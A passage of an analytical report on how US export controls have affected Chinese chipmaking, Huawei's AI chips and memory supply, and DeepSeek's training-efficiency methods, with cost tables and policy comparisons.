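Expansion on this scale usually brings learning by doing, so unit costs have probably fallen fast, but there is little direct evidence and prices are a poor guide to costs. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Its profit nearly tripled from a year earlier to $479.2 million, and it was raising prices. TrendForce (2026) reported in *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* that Hua Hong was running at 102.8% of its rated capacity.

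Prices have risen partly because of strong demand for the older chips that support AI processors. But US sanctions also leave SMIC with customers who have few other suppliers to choose from. By the third quarter, 90.8% of its revenue came from China, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. A company in that position can charge more even as its costs fall. SMIC's owners also don't seem to be demanding quick returns. It spent $8.1 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, according to TrendForce, nearly 12 times the $685.1 million profit that KrASIA reports for the year.

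The controls mostly did not restrict older chips. Chinese factories making them could keep buying foreign tools and try Chinese ones alongside them, which is probably a better way to learn than having to replace everything at once. So if the controls sped up progress in older chips, it was mainly because companies feared further US restrictions.

Chinese toolmakers might also have learned a good deal under open trade. CSIS describes how Tesla's presence in China made local suppliers of electric-car parts larger and more sophisticated, and how those suppliers then sold to Tesla's Chinese competitors. Many workers Tesla had trained reportedly left for those competitors too. Foreign toolmakers with big Chinese operations could have had a similar effect. But they had been selling in China for many years before the controls, and Chinese toolmakers had still won only a small part of the market.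 For that reason, etching and deposition tools for older chips are the most likely case of a full backfire in Chinese chipmaking, though the evidence does not prove one.

### The leading edge without EUV

For advanced chips, the evidence suggests that export controls slowed cost declines. SMIC wanted an EUV machine and had the money for one, so without the Dutch ban it would probably have started using EUV around 2020. It would have needed several years to master the process, but ASML's engineers would have helped. SMIC instead spent those years on a method that TSMC had already stopped using for its most advanced chips. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips, while SMIC is still trying to make 5-nanometre chips at a reasonable cost.

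SMIC's engineers have become very good at multi-patterning, and some of that skill will remain useful if they ever get EUV machines, since the finest layers can need more than one exposure even with EUV. Multi-patterning also gives Chinese toolmakers more business, because each extra exposure requires more etching and often more deposition. But these gains seem unlikely to outweigh the loss of EUV for SMIC, whose problem is the cost of making each working advanced chip.

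CSIS relays reports that scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have developed a Chinese EUV machine. The team reportedly included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. This would be a remarkable achievement, but a laboratory machine is far from one that can print thousands of good wafers a day. CSIS gives no indication that the Shenzhen machine has printed a working chip.

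The control probably made this project more urgent. If SMIC could buy EUV machines from ASML, it would have little use for an unproven Chinese one, just as the Soviet gas ministry preferred Western turbines to Soviet prototypes. The ban may therefore speed up the arrival of a Chinese EUV machine while delaying affordable advanced chips. The project's reported reliance on ASML's people and parts also makes it a poor example of a country innovating in isolation, and another team could not easily repeat it if those sources were no longer available.

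Chinese makers are also working on immersion machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, SMIC has been testing one designed for 28-nanometre chips and is using it with multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre chips. A reliable Chinese immersion machine would remove the risk that China's existing lines will have to close for lack of foreign equipment.

### Stockpiles and suppliers in other countries

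The Netherlands did not fully impose its controls on immersion machines until September 2024, which Fedasiuk and Torres say gave Chinese firms two years to stock up. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's DUV sales in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, so if the same share applied to them, China got about 90, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical maximum for each of these lithography machines at 2.4 million exposures a year. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs about 100 exposures, 90 machines running nonstop could print roughly 180,000 wafers a month, four times the capacity that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. In practice, the machines stop for repairs, and many of them print older chips. Even so, a lack of lithography machines is probably not limiting SMIC's advanced output at present. Poor yields or shortages of other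 equipment are more likely causes.

This weakens Fedasiuk and Torres's case for banning further sales, because a ban would take effect slowly in a country that already owns several hundred DUV machines. Their proposal to restrict servicing could work faster, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it on site.

China also turned to suppliers outside the United States. Bonnet and colleagues used monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of US-restricted products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. American exports of the restricted chips to China fell 21%, but those of chipmaking equipment showed no clear fall. Equipment exports to China from the other economies they studied rose an average of 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. They rose 139% from the European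 Union and 65% from Japan, but fell from Taiwan.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. China was building chip factories quickly, and Bonnet and colleagues suggest that long-planned industrial policy supported the expansion. Their method accounts for changes in China's total trade with each exporter and in each exporter's worldwide sales of each product. It cannot fully separate the effect of the US controls from the effects of a boom in Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment in particular, or of a rush to buy before the Dutch rules tightened. The estimated increase was 28% after the October 2022 controls but 74.2% after those of November 2023, when such a rush would have been under way.

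These purchases weakened both the control and the incentive it created to innovate, since a factory with spare ASML machines has little reason to put up with a Chinese prototype. Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography, where Chinese factories stocked up heavily, but lithography equipment is also the hardest kind to make.

For other tools the effect may be the opposite. A factory that can open because ASML sells it lithography machines also needs furnaces, etchers and cleaning equipment, some of which it can buy from Naura and its Chinese rivals. If every allied country had cut China off completely in 2019, Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer new factories to learn in. The leaky controls of the past few years may have been unusually good for these toolmakers, because they frightened buyers but still let them build factories.

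What happens next depends partly on US policy. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described that policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing controls more strictly, with something in between the most likely outcome. The industry observers whom Ma quotes in the state-run Global Times say the move to domestic chips is irreversible whatever the US does. Earlier cases raise some doubt about this, since British mills went back to American cotton and the Soviet Union resumed importing pipe as soon as it could. But those buyers had less reason than Chinese chipmakers do to expect another embargo, and a chipmaker that has spent years getting a Chinese etching machine to work may see no reason to replace it.

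## Huawei and the Chinese market for AI chips

US export controls shield Chinese designers of AI chips from competition with Nvidia, but also cut them off from foreign factories and memory chips. Huawei, the largest of these firms, has gained many customers but struggles to make enough chips for them.

### Banned, licensed and rented chips

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the ban was meant to hinder China from developing or running AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips.

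Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links between chips. A second round of controls, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) dates to 17 October 2023, covered those too, so Nvidia offered a much weaker chip called the H20. In 2025 the US government banned the H20, then lifted the ban. SemiAnalysis reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying China would not restart its shipments of rare earths and magnets until H20 sales resumed.

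But the Chinese government was pressing the country's big technology firms not to buy the H20. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, since any American chips would have eased China's shortage. SemiAnalysis expected the government to relent once Huawei ran short of memory.

In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and the US eased its licensing policy in January. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. But Beijing restricted imports again. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended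 on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, the chip it succeeded. The chips in Hong Kong therefore amount to about two thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce in all of 2026, going by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Beijing has kept refusing even after getting a better offer than the H20, which suggests that it is willing to go short of computing power to keep the home market for Chinese suppliers.

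Chinese firms could also legally use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. SemiAnalysis reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its models in the United States this way. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule.

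Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model.

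The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers. It formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

Restricted chips have reached China under all of these rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) counts restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts that have ended up there. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Even if all the chips were H100s, there would be about a million of them, and their combined computing power would exceed that of Huawei's 2026 output.

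### Who sells AI chips in China

The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. It expected the share held by Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to rise from 46% to 56%. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23% in 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he relies on Huawei's own data, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

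As with chipmaking tools, Chinese suppliers' market share can rise simply because foreign suppliers are selling less, so a rising share does not show that users have enough chips. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had sold out of the Ascend 910C by August 2026, but that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that a protected home market can still fund research and bigger factories. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values the deal at $2.56 billion. With an order of that size, Huawei can commit to its suppliers in advance.

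Customers like DeepSeek also find faults in a chipmaker's software. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is good partly because leading AI companies have spent years pushing it to its limits and telling Nvidia what broke. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks export controls could start the same cycle of use and repair for Huawei by pushing more work onto its chips. It says the cycle is only just beginning, and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

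Learning by doing should lower manufacturing costs too. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, so another 1.5 million in 2026 would slightly more than double the total. If unit cost falls by a fifth with each doubling, it would drop by about 22%. But many of the earlier chips relied on foreign parts. TSMC made nearly 3 million of the silicon dies for them, in breach of US controls, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea supplied memory. Huawei gained experience in design, packaging and software, but Chinese chip factories and memory makers learned less than the shipment figures suggest.

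### What computing power costs

Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, compared with roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. Quotes vary widely. DeepSeek's reported order works out to $16,000 a chip, but in September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000), according to Sina's *单卡最高超25万，华为AI芯片大涨价！* (2026).

The table uses the chips' peak speeds on 4-bit numbers, in petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second). Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its data, and it often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a finished model.

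| Chip and price | Price per petaflop | Price per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at $40,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Ascend 950DT at $16,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Ascend 950DT at $35,000 | $17,500 | $8,750 |

Arithmetic on a Huawei chip therefore costs about three to six times as much as it would on an Nvidia chip at the normal price. Huawei is competitive on bandwidth at the lower prices but not at the September price. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's better software gets more performance out of each chip. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100.

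Prices have also been rising for Chinese buyers. In September, Huawei quoted prices 20–50% higher than two months earlier because memory had become scarce, and Cambricon raised its prices too. Huawei can spend the extra money on research, so the increase may speed up later progress. For now, it makes AI more expensive in China, and a supplier with a long queue of buyers has little reason to pass on any production savings.

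Huawei's progress slowed when it had to replace TSMC. The newer 950 chip has less computing power than the 910C of 2025, by the measure that US rules use. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends more on SMIC, whose yields on large dies are poor. The 950 may still be better for much AI work, because it can handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers efficiently, which the 910C could not.

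### A lag of about four years

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 is also only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the most favourable end of the uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6%.

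The 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the Epoch AI work, Somala and Bye (2026) expect the lag to stay at around four years until 2030. The ratio between the two firms' best chips will still grow, to about 17.5 by 2027, because Nvidia is improving its chips so quickly.

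McGuire had reached similar conclusions nine months earlier, although his main forecast was that Huawei would make only 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. Epoch AI's later figures are 800,000 and 1.5 million, much closer to the assumptions McGuire called aggressive. Outsiders have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei can produce, but Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling Huawei's output barely changes the comparison.

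Huawei has also brought its plans forward. McGuire expected it to match the H200 in late 2027 with the Ascend 960, but a version with twice the H200's memory bandwidth is now due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). If Huawei keeps to that date, the October 2022 controls will have kept China from making a chip of that standard for less than five years. The controls look much more effective when Huawei's chips are compared with Nvidia's newest, which will be several generations past the H200 by then.

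### Getting more from weak transistors

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more. But Huawei plans to make its chips several times faster by 2028, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from something other than denser transistors.

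The simplest method is to put more silicon into each package, the finished unit that holds the processor dies and their memory. But larger dies have lower yields, and larger packages are more likely to fail in assembly, which wastes expensive parts. If a package has six components and each has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, about 89% of packages will work. With twelve components, about 78% will work, and each failure wastes twice as many components. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, so Nvidia gains from the same method and has stronger dies to start with.

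Somala and Bye expect Huawei to get another large gain from low-precision arithmetic. A chip can do more operations with the same silicon if each number has fewer bits. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding errors grow, and engineers must work out which parts of a model can tolerate them. This is easier when running a finished model than when training one. Nvidia's chips also use 4-bit numbers, which the sevenfold gap with the B300 already takes into account.

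Huawei's most ambitious plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that the first one has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. Phone chips are good for learning the technique because they are small, stay fairly cool and sell in tens of millions. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks will have two good dies. At the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work, and fewer than 2% of stacks would have two good ones. Testing dies before bonding them would help, but it would not make large dies easier to produce, and a stacked AI chip must also shed hundreds of watts of heat.

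The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits in 2028, so Huawei is unlikely to gain a lead from the technique. Huawei's work on stacking is still a good example of how controls can steer research. Unlike the best lithography machines, the machines that bond chips together are mostly free of US restrictions, and Epoch AI thinks this influenced Huawei's choice. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

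Huawei is strongest in very large clusters. Nvidia links 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. Huawei already links 384, and planned to ship a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 at the end of 2026. By its specifications, the SuperPoD has as much raw computing power as about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

A SuperPoD needs far more switches, optical cables, electricity and floor space than those 17 racks. It also can't let every chip communicate with every other at full speed. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so programmers have to keep related work on nearby chips, as C-DAC's programmers did with PARAM. Failures are also more frequent. If an average chip lasted five years, a 72-chip system would lose one every 25 days, while a SuperPoD would lose four or five a day. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need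 to judge how well it copes. Its clusters are also limited by the number of chips it can make.

### Not enough memory

The number of chips Huawei can make depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, more than two years after it first banned sales of AI chips. During that time, Chinese designers had some protection from Nvidia's competition and could still buy foreign memory.

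Chinese buyers also had plenty of warning. SemiAnalysis estimates that they stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
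|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei gets around part of the shortage by splitting the work of an AI model between two versions of the same chip, one of the clearest examples of induced innovation in the chip dispute. The 950PR processes the user's request. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched, so the chip can use slower memory. Generating the answer takes much more data per calculation, so Huawei uses the 950DT, which has the scarce HBM. SemiAnalysis had written in 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Using it for the first stage roughly quadrupled the number of chips Huawei could supply with Chinese memory.

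SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculated how far this would narrow Nvidia's lead over Huawei if Huawei had only Chinese memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its faster chips get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its overall lead only falls to about 100 times.

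Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supplied it in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

The memory control has probably sped up the development of Chinese HBM, because Huawei would otherwise have kept buying from Samsung. But CXMT also drew on engineers hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, knowledge gained from American and Japanese toolmakers, and equipment it stockpiled in case it was put on the Entity List, which it never was. The control clearly reduced Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimated that the processor dies available for 2026 would have been enough for more than 5 million 910Cs if Huawei could have bought the memory. With Nvidia competing freely, Huawei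 might not have found buyers for that many, but it would have had a much better chip to sell than the 950PR.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He and others warn that controls build up Chinese rivals, and argue that sales would keep Chinese firms reliant on American chips. On the other side, Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many China hawks as believing that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, so a lead of even a few years could be decisive. The sooner that happens, the less it matters how long the controls last. A brief from ICLE, a law and economics centre, relays the technology analyst Ben Thompson's worry that if the important advances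 are ten or more years away, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American firms revenue.

Rhodium Group modelled both policies. Under strict enforcement, the United States stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, it lets Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies. The table shows the ratio of the computing power the United States would have in 2030 to what Chinese firms would have. These gaps are smaller than the one between Nvidia and Huawei because they include all the computing power each side can use, including imported and rented chips.

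| Policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |

Suppose Huang is completely right, so that strict enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese production and selling chips guarantees slow growth. The gap in 2030 is then 5 times under either policy. If he is only partly right, the gap is larger on average under strict enforcement. In 2027, the gap is 12 times under strict enforcement, compared with 7 times if chips are sold. On these figures, denying China chips never leaves it with more computing power in 2030 than selling them would, even if denial speeds up Chinese production.

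Supporters of sales could answer that it matters who controls the chips. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power in 2030 in every case. If Chinese production is slow, China has about 6 units under strict enforcement and 20 under the transactional policy. If production is fast, it has about 20 and 33. Access to American chips adds about 14 units either way. That is 70% of China's total when production is slow, and Washington could threaten to cut it off. When production is fast it is about 40%, and China could manage much better without it. Sales give the United States real leverage only if they keep Chinese production slow, and in the meantime it has to let China train and run AI models on the extra computing power.

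Selling H200s in China would probably not slow Chinese chip production much at present. Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, so it would lose few sales to Nvidia. More H200s would probably force Huawei to lower its prices, leaving it less money for research, and would give AI companies less reason to help fix its software. However, SemiAnalysis argues that China will keep pursuing self-sufficiency whatever Nvidia sells, and will rely on imported chips only until Chinese factories are ready.

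Beijing's behaviour supports this view. The Soviet gas ministry and India's space agency neglected domestic projects because they could choose imports, but Chinese AI companies cannot freely do so. The government turned away large numbers of H200s that those companies wanted. As long as it keeps doing this, Beijing protects part of Huawei's market, and Washington cannot remove that protection by issuing more licences. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who expect a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, although one of them also thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American AI models could last for quite some time.

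Nvidia's sales in China might hold Huawei back more in a few years. Once Chinese memory is plentiful, Huawei will be able to fill more orders, so each chip Nvidia sells there will be more likely to take a sale from Huawei. But by then, Beijing will have even less need to let Chinese companies buy from Nvidia.

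## Efficient AI training on restricted chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o in a comparison by SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek said the training run cost $5.6 million and used H800s, the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2022 controls. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia soon lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day.

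Many commentators concluded that the controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail, so readers can check which ones were responses to the controls and which would have made sense on any chip.

### How the H800 differed from the H100

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, describes two ways Nvidia made the H800 weaker than the unrestricted H100. Nvidia reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. It also slowed NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server, from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The H800 was still about as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that AI training needs.

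Slow links matter because a large model has to be split across chips, which must keep exchanging results and may have to wait for them. The NVLink figures count both directions, so an H800 can send 200 gigabytes a second to other chips in its server. It can send only 50 gigabytes a second to other servers, over a separate network. Links inside a server are therefore four times as fast as links between servers, compared with nine times for an H100 on the same network.

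### Where the savings came from

V3's biggest saving in arithmetic came from a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, on every token (a word or part of a word). In most of V3's layers, a router picks 8 out of 256 small networks, or experts, to process each token, and one more expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

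This design reduces computation but adds communication between chips, because the experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers and each token's data has to reach the right experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one batch of data while it exchanges data for another. If each task takes a second, overlapping them cuts the total time from two seconds to little more than one.

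They also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A chip sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, where NVLink carries it to the chips that hold the token's experts. Each token uses eight experts, so without the limit it might have crossed the slower network eight times instead of at most four.

Many developers also split single calculations across the chips in a server, a method called tensor parallelism. This requires the chips to exchange data constantly over NVLink, so DeepSeek avoided it in training. To fit the model into memory without tensor parallelism, the engineers had the chips recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them.

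DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one unusually large number can cause the small ones around it to round to zero. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

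The last major technique mostly helps when people use the finished model. As a model generates text, it keeps a cache of numbers about every earlier token. V3 compresses this cache to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's model. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Does it answer the H800's slow links? |
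|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No, it adds traffic |
| Compressed cache | Memory when running the model | No |
| 8-bit numbers | Arithmetic and memory | Partly, since there is less data to send |
| Overlapping computation and communication | Waiting time | Yes |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Partly, since it would also help H100s |
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Yes |

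The techniques that saved the most arithmetic and memory thus had the least to do with the H800's slow links between chips. The techniques engineers used to cope with those links mainly reduced wasted chip time.

### What $5.576 million paid for

The main training stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 more, and post-training, which taught it to follow instructions and reason, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

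CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says the figure leaves out post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes it, at $10,000. DeepSeek stated at the time that the figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of serving users, and the cost of training the R1-series model whose answers DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning.

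These omissions are large. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If all those chips were as fast as H800s (the H20s are slower), they could supply 2.788 million GPU-hours in 56 hours. The $5.576 million is a fair measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trained one model, but a company starting from nothing would have had to spend far more to get the same result.

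### Whether DeepSeek would have done it anyway

Most of the basic ideas are older than the chip controls. The V3 report cites work on mixtures of experts from 2017 and 2021, low-precision training from 2017, and pipeline schedules from 2018. A proposal for 8-bit training formats appeared in September 2022, a month before the first chip rule. DeepSeek's compressed cache and DualPipe came later, but the cache is useful on any chip.

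DeepSeek also had an earlier reason to care about efficiency. High-Flyer traded shares at high speed, a business in which firms compete to calculate fractions of a second faster. By mid-2022 it had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chips on sale.

Training was also getting cheaper everywhere. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and designs improve AI about threefold a year for a given amount of compute. At that rate, a developer in December 2024 would have needed about an eleventh of the compute needed in October 2022 for the same performance. CSIS concludes that V3 continued this trend and was surprising because a Chinese company had done it. The cost of running models had been falling even faster. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford report that the price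 of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before V3 came out.

The comparison with Meta gives more support to the idea that scarcity helped. V3 needed a tenth as much compute per token as Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which was released only five months earlier. The usual trend would have cut compute by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. Meta had plenty of chips and may have felt less need to economise. But Meta was only one of the unrestricted developers, and another, the French company Mistral, had released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. CSIS also reports that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret. Because those companies rarely publish training costs, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had matched V3's overall savings.

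Jin and colleagues come closest to comparing China and the United States directly. They counted how often researchers at Chinese and American institutions contributed to AI papers on six kinds of efficiency from 2022 to 2025. After the October 2022 controls, China's output rose relative to America's in areas such as compressing models, adapting them with limited computing resources and running them on small devices.

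This is weak evidence that the controls caused a shift, because Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers rather than shares. Suppose China and America each publish 100 AI papers, 10 of them on efficiency. If China's total doubles, America's grows by 20%, and efficiency's share stays at 10% in both countries, China will publish 20 efficiency papers and America 12, without any change in emphasis. China's AI research was growing faster than America's. The data also cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether the two countries had been on parallel trends.

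DeepSeek's staff describe the controls as a burden. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this gap to the use of the H800 instead of the H100. The gap seems too large for the chip alone to explain, because DeepSeek overlapped most of V3's communication with computation. It may also reflect weaker methods or data.

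Zhao and colleagues add that the network they designed for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. These figures allow a rough version of the third test, the comparison with continued access. Having eight times as many chips would have increased DeepSeek's effective compute as much as almost two years of efficiency gains at the industry's usual pace. The controls could have left DeepSeek better off only if they brought its methods forward by about that much, and nothing in V3's design suggests a jump of that size.

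### What theory predicts about efficiency research

The earlier model of a single scarce input fits AI training well, where K is the amount of compute, A is the efficiency of the training method, and AK is effective compute. In this model, a shortage of compute encourages efficiency research only if −x f″(x)/f′(x) is above 1.

In experiments on language models, the part of the error that more compute can remove tends to shrink as a power of compute. This is the earlier case f(x) = −x^(−a), which barely meets the condition because the ratio is 1 + a and a is small. With a = 0.05, roughly what early studies found, halving the available compute raises the payoff from a given percentage gain in efficiency by only 3.5%, and cutting compute tenfold raises it by only 12%.

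A small change in how people value AI can reverse the result. Customers may pay much more for the best model than for one slightly behind it, so that value rises faster than error falls. If value grows with effective compute to the power 0.1, for example, the ratio is 0.9, and a tenfold cut reduces the payoff by 21%. A company with a huge data centre then has more reason than DeepSeek to look for better methods. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, describing much the same incentive. He said that companies put all their efficiency gains into training smarter models.

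Theory thus gives little reason to expect a general shortage of compute to increase efficiency research by much. A shortage of one kind of hardware can have a larger effect on which problems researchers work on. Extra computing power is a poor substitute for fast links between chips, so slow links make methods that send less data or hide the delay much more valuable. DeepSeek's work on overlapping communication with computation fits that prediction well, and it is the part of its engineers' work that the controls most likely changed.

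### Tencent's model on a weaker chip

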